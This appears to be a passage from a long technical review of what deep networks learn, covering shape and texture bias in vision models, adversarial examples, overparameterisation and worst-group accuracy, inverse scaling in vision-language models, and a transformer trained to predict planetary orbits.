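| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
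| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was removed, but only 28% when local shape was removed by shuffling squares of the picture. Each square keeps its texture, so a network that relied on texture alone should have kept most of its accuracy after shuffling. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test had made this look like a texture bias. They acknowledge that shuffling also creates blocky edges, which may reduce accuracy for other reasons. Modern training methods often blank out parts of the pictures, so some of the improvement from 28% to 62% with these methods may come from practice with damaged pictures rather than better use of shape.

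In July 2026 a direct reply reversed the conclusion. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that shuffling squares may simply destroy more information than smoothing does. A larger drop in accuracy would then reflect the damage to the picture as well as the network's reliance on the cue. To compare like with like, they measured how well a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements separates the categories:

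$$J = \frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}}, \qquad \text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

The researchers blurred pictures to remove texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. They then compared blurred and warped pictures with similar damage, where a damage of 0.5 means that the alteration halved the separation. All five of their convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture.

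This reply does not settle the matter, because Jiang and colleagues also changed how the images were altered. They replaced shuffling with warping, which creates no blocky edges, and used a blur that removes more than texture. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a blur of this kind preserved less shape than the edge-keeping filter did (0.66 against 0.80, where 1 is an intact picture). Some of the accuracy lost to blurring may therefore come from lost contours.

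Kim and colleagues instead showed networks each cue on its own. They chose ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries, and recorded how high each network ranked the correct label. A standard ResNet-50 did about equally well on both, with a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 is neutral. The same network scored 0.77 on the cue-conflict test.

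Whether a conventionally trained network relies more on texture or on local shape thus depends on how the experimenter separates the two. This is hard to do, since a texture is often a small shape repeated many times. There is much stronger evidence against a fixed preference built into convolutional networks. When Geirhos and colleagues changed the training pictures, the shape bias of the same ResNet-50 design rose from 22% to 81%.

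Texture is not always a surface regularity. A wheat field seen from above is hardly more than a texture, whereas a cat in elephant skin would still be a cat. Burgert and colleagues repeated their test with ResNet-50 networks trained on five medical and five satellite datasets. Without texture, the satellite networks lost much more accuracy than networks trained on everyday photographs did, but they were less sensitive to the loss of local shape. All the medical networks except the one trained on chest X-rays, which have no colour, depended heavily on colour, which is often a real diagnostic sign in skin and tissue samples. Reducing texture lowered accuracy moderately on tissue and blood-cell images and only a little on skin and retina images. Finding that a network relies on texture or colour therefore does not show that it has learned the wrong thing, unless one also knows what makes the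 label correct.

### How newer models score

Newer models come much closer to people on all of these tests. CLIP kept 75.8% of its accuracy without local shape, and people kept 76.3%. On Kim and colleagues' single-cue pictures, versions of CLIP and of DINOv2, a model trained on pictures without labels, were consistently biased toward shape. In the cue-conflict test, a large version of CLIP has a shape bias of 60%. Imagen, an image generator that researchers adapted for classification, has a shape bias of 99%, slightly above the human score.

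Imagen's score, however, can be explained by how it resizes pictures. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen shrinks every picture from 224 to 64 pixels a side before classifying it, which removes the high frequencies. When they blurred the test pictures for the large CLIP model, without retraining it, its shape bias rose steadily with the amount of blur. Its errors also became more like people's, with agreement about which pictures are hard rising from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.31 for Imagen. They suggest that the blur imitates human vision, which also filters out fine detail when a picture appears only briefly. A model can therefore have a high shape bias simply because the texture was removed from its input.

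A better test of shape would not reward a model for ignoring texture. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used an image generator to make pairs of pictures in which both pictures contain the same 16 square patches, arranged differently. The patches might form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A model scores a point only if it gets both pictures right, which happens by chance in fewer than 2% of cases. The best of 86 models came close to the human score. They included versions of DINOv2 and of SigLIP, a model trained on pictures and text.

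Two of the models had the same transformer design and similar accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%. The one trained on labelled pictures got 24% of the pairs right, and the SigLIP model got 78%, so ImageNet accuracy gave almost no indication of which could use the arrangement of parts. Training on repainted pictures, which had greatly raised the shape bias of ResNet-50, barely changed the anagram score. To find out how the better models use arrangement, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches in a DINOv2 model could exchange information. The score collapsed when they blocked exchanges between distant patches, but blocking exchanges between neighbours had little effect. The model had learned to relate distant parts of an object, which comes closer to explanatory structure than a list of textures does.

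Newer models still favour some cues over others. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) applies the conflict design to models that take both pictures and text, using colour words printed in ink of a different colour. The written word consistently had more influence than the ink colour across model designs and visual conditions.

### Patterns that people cannot see

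Texture and shape are both visible. Networks also respond to patterns that are not, which is why adversarial examples exist. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that people notice nothing, but that a network misclassifies, often with high confidence. To make one, an attacker uses the same calculation as in training but adjusts the pixels instead of the parameters:

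$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; \ell(f(x'), t)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $t$ the wrong label the attacker wants, $\ell$ the loss, $f$ the network and $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these failures come from the data, whereas many researchers had regarded them as quirks of the networks.

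They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every picture:

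$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A feature is non-robust if it helps classify ordinary images but a tiny change to an image can make it indicate the wrong class. Standard training rewards robust and non-robust features in the same way.

To show that networks can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for every training picture in CIFAR-10, choosing the new labels at random, and trained a new network on the result. The new network classified 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

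A second version of the experiment answers the objection that the alterations might have added faint traces of visible features. In this version, each new label depended on the old one, so all dog pictures might be relabeled as cats and all cat pictures as ships. A network that learned the visible objects from these pictures would misclassify nearly every unaltered picture, but the network Ilyas and colleagues trained still got 43.7% right. Because these patterns are in the data, separately trained networks tend to learn the same ones, which helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often works on another.

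Some adversarial examples work differently. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed some from which a new network can learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in the weights of one network.

Researchers disagree about what the invisible patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many of them are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than accidents of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are generally useful and proposes a stricter test: if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

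Editing a photograph never changes the animal that was photographed, even if the edit paints over a dog's ears. So the fact that an attacker can reverse the patterns while the dog stays a dog doesn't show that they are surface regularities. That depends on where the patterns come from. A pattern produced by the animal, such as very fine whiskers, should also appear in pictures from other cameras and other places, while one produced by the camera, the file compression or the way someone assembled the collection will disappear when those change. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on pictures from the same collection they used for training, so their result fits either explanation.

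The answer also depends on how the correct label is determined. People decide what counts as a picture of a cat, so a classifier that changes its answer when people see no change is wrong. But doctors use a biopsy to determine whether a tumour is malignant, so a pattern in a scan that no radiologist can see might still be a real sign of the disease. That sign would be fragile, since a tiny change to the image could reverse it.

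Resisting an adversarial attack doesn't prove that a network has learned explanatory structure either. Wang and colleagues found that labels with strong frequency shortcuts held up better than others against a simple attack, though the same kinds of shortcut failed on drawings. They probably did better because the attack hardly alters textures.

If a network's answer depends partly on invisible patterns, an explanation that mentions only ears and whiskers is incomplete, and a complete one would include patterns that mean nothing to the reader. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that methods which make explanations look more sensible can hide what the network used, and that networks will have to be trained differently before their explanations can be both understandable and faithful.

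## What very large parameter counts change

The networks that pick up textures and invisible patterns usually have far more parameters than training examples. Statisticians long expected such a model to memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but deep networks do well on new pictures on average. Adding parameters has sometimes made them rely more on surface cues and sometimes less.

### The classical expectation and the random-label experiment

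*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the classical theory with a shopper who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango is good. Each mango is a point in a square, and the simplest kind of model draws a straight line across it and classifies every mango on one side as good. For three mangoes that do not lie in a row, a line can produce any of the eight possible labellings, so a perfect fit is no evidence that colour and softness matter. With four mangoes, there is always at least one labelling that no line can produce, so a perfect fit starts to be evidence that they do. The capacity of a class of models can be measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way, which is 3 for straight lines.

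The main theorem of the theory assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. If the VC dimension is finite and there are enough examples, the error on the training set will probably be close to the error on new examples, for every model in the class at once. The smaller the dimension, the fewer examples this takes. If the dimension is infinite, there is no such guarantee. In neural networks capacity grows with the number of weights, so the theory implies that a network should be small relative to its data, but large enough that some setting of its weights fits well.

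*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that this theory could not explain why deep networks work. The researchers took CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that the labels had no relationship to the pictures. A convolutional network called Inception, with 1,649,402 parameters for 50,000 training pictures, fitted all the random labels. It scored 9.78% on new pictures, which is about chance. The same design trained on the true labels also fitted every training example, but scored 85.75% on new pictures.

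The network reached that second score without regularisation, meaning measures that discourage an overly close fit, such as a penalty on large weights. Adding two such measures raised the score to 89.05%. These measures help, but they are not the main reason the network works. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

A class of models that can fit random labels for 50,000 pictures has a capacity of roughly 50,000 or more, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a network trained on that many pictures. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labelling of $n$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 50,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 103,072 parameters. The parameter count also doesn't determine how well a network does on new data. A plain network without convolutions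 had 1,735,178 parameters, slightly more than Inception, and also fitted the true and the random labels, but it scored 52.39% on new pictures.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training example, but their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. The networks used the same parameters to learn the remaining pattern and memorise the rest.

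### Why the error peaks and then falls again

Under the classical theory, the error on new data should fall as a model grows, then rise and not fall again. Freeborn describes a different pattern that researchers found, called double descent. The error falls, rises to a peak around the interpolation threshold (the size at which the model first fits every training example exactly), and then falls again as the model grows further.

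A small linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose a label equals a single real cue plus noise, and there are two training examples. The cue is 1 in both, but noise makes their labels 1.1 and 0.9. The correct prediction for a new case with a cue of 1 is 1.

A model with one parameter multiplies the cue by a weight. The best weight is 1, which misses each training label by 0.1 and gets the new case right. Now add a second parameter for an irrelevant feature, which happens to be 0.05 in the first example and 0.04 in the second. Two parameters can fit two labels exactly, so this model is at the interpolation threshold. Its weights have to satisfy

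$$w_1 + 0.05\,w_2 = 1.1, \qquad w_1 + 0.04\,w_2 = 0.9$$

and the only solution is $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 20$. The model has to account for a difference of 0.2 between the labels with a difference of 0.01 between the features, which takes an enormous weight. If the irrelevant feature is −0.05 in the new case, the prediction is −0.9.

We next add 100 more irrelevant features, each either 0.05 or −0.05, with the two examples agreeing on half of them. The previous solution still fits if the new weights are all zero, but so do infinitely many others. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights spreads the weight across all the features in which the examples differ, so no irrelevant feature needs a large weight.

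| Parameters | Error on each training label | Weight on the real cue | Largest weight on an irrelevant feature | Prediction for the new case (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 20 | −0.90 |
| 102 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.04 | about 0.89 |

The sum of squared weights is about 400 for the model with two parameters and about 1 for the one with 102. Training finds the small solution without an explicit penalty on large weights. If a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and training minimises the squared error, each step adds multiples of the training examples to the weights. Such steps can reach only one exact fit, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues suggested that something similar helps deep networks, but noted that it does not explain why some architectures do better than others.

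The model with one parameter is still the best of the three, because I gave it the right cue and nothing else.

The designers of a real network do not know the right cues in advance, so a larger model can also gain by including useful features that a smaller one lacks.

Many researchers describe the preference for small weights as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical justification for this principle does not carry over. A theorem in the classical theory connects the simplicity of a whole class of models to performance on new data, but no such theorem covers the size of a single model's weights. The example supports their objection. Preferring small weights favours features with large input values, which helps only if those are the features that matter. If all the irrelevant features were ten times as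 large, the solution with the smallest weights would put a weight of only 0.07 on the real cue and predict a value close to 0 instead of 1.

### Learning the background and memorising the exceptions

Double descent concerns average error on data from the same source, and a network can do well on average while using a rule that fails on rare cases. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study such failures. In its composite training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A 50-layer network trained in the standard way classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird type and background was 60.0%.

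*ExMap* (2024) lists how many training pictures each group contains. The last column shows how much each picture counts in the reweighted training described below.

| Group | Training pictures | Weight of each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.4 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 26.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 85.6 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 4.5 |

The 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the 4,795 pictures, so errors on that group barely affect the average. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, asked what happens to the rare groups as a model grows. They mainly used a reweighted objective, which gives all four groups the same total influence on training:

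$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the group of picture $i$, and $\hat{p}_{g_i}$ is that group's share of the training set. One waterbird on land counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land.

Suppose the bird's shape gives the right answer for 90% of the pictures in every group. The background gives the right answer for 95% of all pictures, but in only two of the four groups. As with the cows and camels, standard training therefore favours the background. With reweighting, a small model that cannot fit the exceptions does best by relying on the shape.

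A large model can fit every picture, whichever cue it mainly uses. Its loss on each picture then approaches zero, even when multiplied by 85.6, so the weights no longer favour one solution over another. The outcome depends instead on the model's inductive bias, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed favours memorising as few examples as possible. This would favour relying on the background, which requires memorising 184 + 56 = 240 exceptions, over relying on the shape, which requires memorising about 480.

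They proved a version of this for a linear model with one core feature, one surface feature and a very large number of noise features. The noise gives each training example its own pattern, which hardly overlaps with the others. To shift the score of one example by an amount $c$, the model can add that example's pattern to its weights, multiplied by $c/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the squared length of the pattern. This barely affects other examples, and it adds $c^2/\sigma^2$ to the sum of squared weights. Memorising therefore has a roughly fixed price per example. For $n$ examples with $n_{\min}$ exceptions, the sums of squared weights satisfy

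$$\|w_{\text{surface}}\|^2 \le a + \frac{b\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{k\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $k$ are constants. The first line of weights belongs to a model that uses the surface feature and memorises the exceptions. The second belongs to any model that fits the data with the core feature, which is noisy and so leaves a fixed share of all examples to memorise. If exceptions are rare enough, the surface solution has the smaller weights, and training chooses it.

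Under the conditions of their theorem, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, while a model without the noise features can misclassify less than a quarter. Those conditions are extreme because at most one example in 2,001 may be an exception, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds. The theorem shows that the mechanism is possible, but experiments are needed to determine whether it operates in realistic data.

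For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues passed the pictures through a fixed network already trained on ImageNet. They mixed its outputs into 1 to 10,000 random features and trained a linear classifier on these. The highest worst-group accuracy, 73.4%, came from a model with 90 random features that did not fit all the training pictures. Models large enough to fit them all reached at most 57.6%, although their average accuracy was higher. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which few of the blond people are men. The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while those that fitted every training picture fell below 40%.

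They tested the explanation more directly on artificial data. When they replaced the surface feature with pure noise, larger models no longer did worse on the rare groups. The same happened when they made all groups equally large. Both results fit the explanation, because a noise feature gives the model nothing to use, and with equal groups, relying on the surface feature still leaves half the examples to memorise.

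The account also suggests throwing away pictures from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. For Waterbirds, that leaves 56 pictures per group, or 224 in total. Classifying these by background would get 112 wrong, while classifying them by shape, at 90% accuracy, would get only about 22 wrong. On CelebA, a large network trained on the 3.4% of the data that remained had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9% and an average accuracy of 88.9%. The best small network with reweighting had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4% and an average of 88.7%.

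Another remedy is to stop a large model from fitting everything, but this helps the rare groups only if the training objective also gives them weight. Sagawa and colleagues tried it in 2019 with group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with the usual settings, no better than standard training, but 86.7% with a much stronger penalty on large weights. With standard training, the same kind of penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, because a network that can no longer fit every picture lowers its average loss most by fitting the common groups.

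### Why another study found no harm from size

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found what looks like the opposite in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several standard image and language networks and trained each one until it fitted nearly all the data. Larger networks never did noticeably worse on the worst group, and sometimes did better. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network pretrained on ImageNet had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one. Size also helped pretrained networks on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another and words such as "never" are a surface cue for contradiction. On CelebA, size made little difference, and networks trained from random parameters did not improve with size on any of the tasks.

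The main difference between the two studies is the training objective. Pham and colleagues gave every example the same weight, because they wanted to know what happens when nobody has labelled the groups. With equal weights, even a small model relies on the background, so its worst-group accuracy is already low. Sagawa and colleagues found the same in an appendix, where worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without reweighting was only about 56% across model sizes. Their main result is that a large model loses the benefit that reweighting gives a small one.

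The studies also differed in what they enlarged. Sagawa and colleagues kept the pretrained network the same in their Waterbirds experiment and increased only the number of random mixtures of its outputs. Pham and colleagues enlarged the pretrained network itself, and a larger one probably recognises birds better before it sees any Waterbirds pictures. This would fit the memorisation account, because if the bird's shape gives the right answer for more than 95% of the pictures, it leaves fewer than 240 exceptions, and a network that relies on it has less to memorise than one that relies on the background. The lack of any improvement in networks without pretraining is also consistent with this explanation, though neither study tested it.

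Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when the groups are unknown and group DRO when they are known. On Waterbirds, their own standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 39.5%, which they compare with the 84.6% that group DRO achieved in 2019.

### Size, data and robustness in vision-language models

Many current image classifiers are vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. Users can give such a model a new set of labels in words, and it picks the one that best matches the picture without further training. It therefore cannot memorise the exceptions in a particular test, and any reliance on surface cues comes from its original training data.

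*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) tested 194 public vision-language models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The tests used ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars is a set of composite pictures, and the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture has two surface cues, a city or country background and an added object such as a traffic light or a cow. The car, the background and the object can each be the city or the country type, which makes eight groups.

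The researchers also compared models that differed only in size. The table shows both those comparisons and the correlations across all 194 models. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in the larger model (percentage points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |
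| Comparisons in which the larger model did better / worse | 25 / 1 | 10 / 16 | 12 / 13 |
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The average fall of 4.2 points on UrbanCars is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. The results are almost evenly split between falls and rises, and individual changes range from a fall of 48 points to a rise of 35. The average fall also comes entirely from two related families of models, SigLIP and SigLIP2, whose nine comparisons average a fall of about 15 points. The other 17 comparisons average a rise of about 1.5. Across the comparisons, extra parameters reliably improved ImageNet accuracy but not resistance to surface cues. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

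Larger models seem to gain accuracy mainly when both surface cues agree with the car. In that group, accuracy had a correlation of 0.52 with model size, compared with only 0.16 when both cues conflicted with the car. The correlation with the amount of training data was about the same in both groups, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at using context, which helps only when the context is right.

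Training data also mattered. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about 2 billion pairs, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone, but DFNDR-2B also adds a processing step called dataset reinforcement, and the two averages cover different model designs. Models trained on DFN-2B, which is filtered but not reinforced, averaged 62.8%, so curation probably helps, but by less than 25 points.

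*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models with multiple-choice questions about 124 ordinary photographs containing misleading cues, such as an umbrella in sunny weather. Increasing the parameter count from 11 to 90 billion lowered one model family's accuracy from 37.9% to 31.5%, a difference of eight photographs. Increasing it from 7 to 32 billion raised another family's accuracy from 33.9% to 37.9%, a difference of five. All four scores are below the 40.7% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers chose photographs that GPT-4o, a similar model, had got wrong. Changing the training data had a much larger effect. A model with 7 billion parameters, further trained on synthetic pictures with a variety of misleading cues, scored 78.4% on kinds of cue it had not been trained on, though it lost about 14 points on ordinary questions.

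### When the smaller model does better

Inverse scaling means that larger models do worse than smaller ones on a task. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues looked for it in *On the Limits of Scale* (October 2026), using 19 vision-language models from four families, with roughly 1 to 235 billion parameters. They divided eight standard benchmarks into narrow types of question and compared every pair of models within a family. They counted a comparison as inverse scaling if it covered at least 20 questions and the smaller model beat the larger one by at least five.

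They found 375 such cases in 10,434 comparisons, and some were large. On jigsaw questions, a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, while one with 32 billion scored 62%. On questions about particle motion and energy, a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters scored 95.1% and one with 27 billion scored 51.2%. Thirteen types of question showed the effect in at least three of the four families, so chance is unlikely to explain all the cases.

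Still, the larger model did better in 74.8% of the comparisons. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest model in each family, the smaller one did better by their criterion in 9 of 666 comparisons. Most of the affected curves rose and fell several times as the models grew, and few declined steadily. Models in the same family can also differ in their training data and image processing, and Saxena and colleagues do not attribute the cases to parameter count alone. The cases also do not show that larger models use more shortcuts, since a model can fail at jigsaws for many reasons. They do show that a model can have a better overall score than a smaller one and still be much worse at one particular skill.

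In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on high-resolution pictures and varied the resolution. They grouped each pairing of a question and a model series by its average accuracy. About half of the pairings fell in a middle range where larger models and sharper pictures usually helped. Another 30.7% averaged below 20% accuracy, and their probability of a correct answer rose by only 0.014 between the settings that used the least and the most compute. The skill a question required predicted this better than the type of scene did.

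There is also evidence that larger models are more robust. Sagawa and colleagues cite earlier work in which overparameterised models performed better under some distribution shifts, and their own larger models did better on rare groups once the training groups were balanced. Sarridis and colleagues found that larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA, although this trend disappeared when only size varied. Some of the most human-like results in tests of shape also come from large recent models such as CLIP and DINOv2. But those models differ from older networks in training as well as size, and Doshi and colleagues found that changing the training alone made a large difference in their visual anagram test.

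### Why readable numbers do not make a readable rule

Anyone with a copy of a network can print all its parameters, but the length of the list is one obstacle to understanding them. The largest model that Sarridis and colleagues tested has 3.6 billion parameters, which would take about 114 years to read at one per second.

In the linear example with 102 parameters, a reader can see what the model does because each weight belongs to a feature with a known meaning. The weight on the real cue is 0.89 and the others are close to zero. In a deep network, only the first layer's weights apply directly to pixels. Later weights apply to the outputs of earlier layers, which have no names.

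Very different lists of numbers can also describe the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output the same. A layer with 100 units can be rearranged in about $10^{158}$ ways. With ReLU, the most common activation function, doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights also changes nothing. A single weight therefore has no fixed meaning apart from the others.

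Freeborn describes a network as flat patches joined at their edges, which suggests another way to read it, one patch at a time. Within a patch, the network's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, which a person could write down. But the patch depends on which units are switched on, and a first layer with 100 units can have up to $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$, each of which can have its own weighted sum. Listing them all would describe the network exactly, but the list would be too long for anyone to use as a rule.

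A smaller parameter count does not solve this by itself. The best Waterbirds model of Sagawa and colleagues had only 90 features, but each was a random mixture of the outputs of an 18-layer network. Two networks of the same size can also learn completely different things. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had the same number of parameters whether it had learned to recognise objects or had memorised random labels, and someone comparing the two sets of parameters one by one would have no obvious way to tell which was which. Testing both networks on new pictures immediately distinguishes them. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found the reliance on backgrounds by sorting test pictures into groups, which they could do because they had chosen the backgrounds themselves.

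## Predicting planetary orbits with and without the law of gravity

Planetary orbits allow a more direct check of what a network learned than photographs do, because physicists know the law that produces orbits. Nobody can write down the full rule that makes a photograph a picture of a cow, so researchers have to infer what an image classifier learned from how it handles altered pictures. Predicting a planet's next position from its earlier ones is a sequence task, but it is close to classification. In the best-known experiment, the network chose each coordinate from 7,000 numbered bins, much as a classifier chooses a label, and learned with the same cross-entropy loss.

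### Two ways to predict an orbit

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Anyone who has enough past positions can fit the ellipse and follow it forward. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by a force that pulls the planet and the sun together:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For one planet around a much heavier star, both methods predict the same positions. Only Newton's method works when several bodies pull strongly on each other, or when a spacecraft fires its engine. The force law therefore transfers to new questions and predicts the effects of interventions, as explanatory structure should.

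Even perfect observations of an orbit can be consistent with more than one force law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a spring whose pull grows in proportion to distance. If both produce an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1, an object circling at that distance moves in exactly the same way under either law, so observing it for longer will not distinguish them. Releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 will, because gravity accelerates it there by 1/4 and the spring by 2. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) adds that the laws are also hard to distinguish on nearly circular orbits.

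### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals, sorting them into bins about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun). The data came to 20 billion tokens (the separate items in a sequence), and the network was a transformer with 109 million parameters.

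On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, meaning that they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. This is slightly less impressive than it looks, because planets move only a short way between observations. Based on the errors that Vafa and colleagues list, repeating the last position would account for about 99.8% of the variation within an orbit. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this rule's one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps.

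The simulated orbits vary in size and shape, which rules out a spring-like force. However, the simulation leaves out the pull between planets, so every orbit is an exact ellipse. The training data therefore doesn't favour a network that computes forces over one that continues each ellipse.

### The inductive bias probe

Since both kinds of network would predict equally well, Vafa and colleagues looked at what the transformer learns next. They reasoned that a physicist who knows Newton's laws can work out a great deal from a few new measurements, because those laws say which quantities matter. A network that had found the same laws should also extrapolate from those quantities. Their test, the inductive bias probe, has four steps:

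1. Describe each moment of an orbit by its true state, which consists of the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity.
2. Build 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset the output is a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, meaning that its training continues on the new task. Then let all 100 copies predict outputs for the same new orbits.
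4. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state instead of a list of positions.

A hundred examples do not determine the correct output everywhere, so the probe does not score accuracy. It measures how similarly the copies treat two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$:

$$\hat{I}(x_i, x_j) = -\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} \big(m_k(x_i) - m_k(x_j)\big)^2$$

where $m_k$ is the copy fine-tuned on dataset $k$. If two moments have nearly the same state, any weighted sum of that state will be nearly the same for both. A network that extrapolated from the state would therefore give them similar outputs in every copy, as the oracle does. The transformer often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for different ones. The same probe also gave weak results for networks trained on the board game Othello.

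### Five formulas for the force

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the transformer could predict the force. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the moments, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches combinations of simple operations for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Each row of the table comes from a different random sample of 1,000 predictions.

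| Sample | Formula recovered for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\dfrac{r\,\big(1.45+\sin(1/\sin(r-0.24))\big)}{1+m_2\,r}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2/r^2$ |

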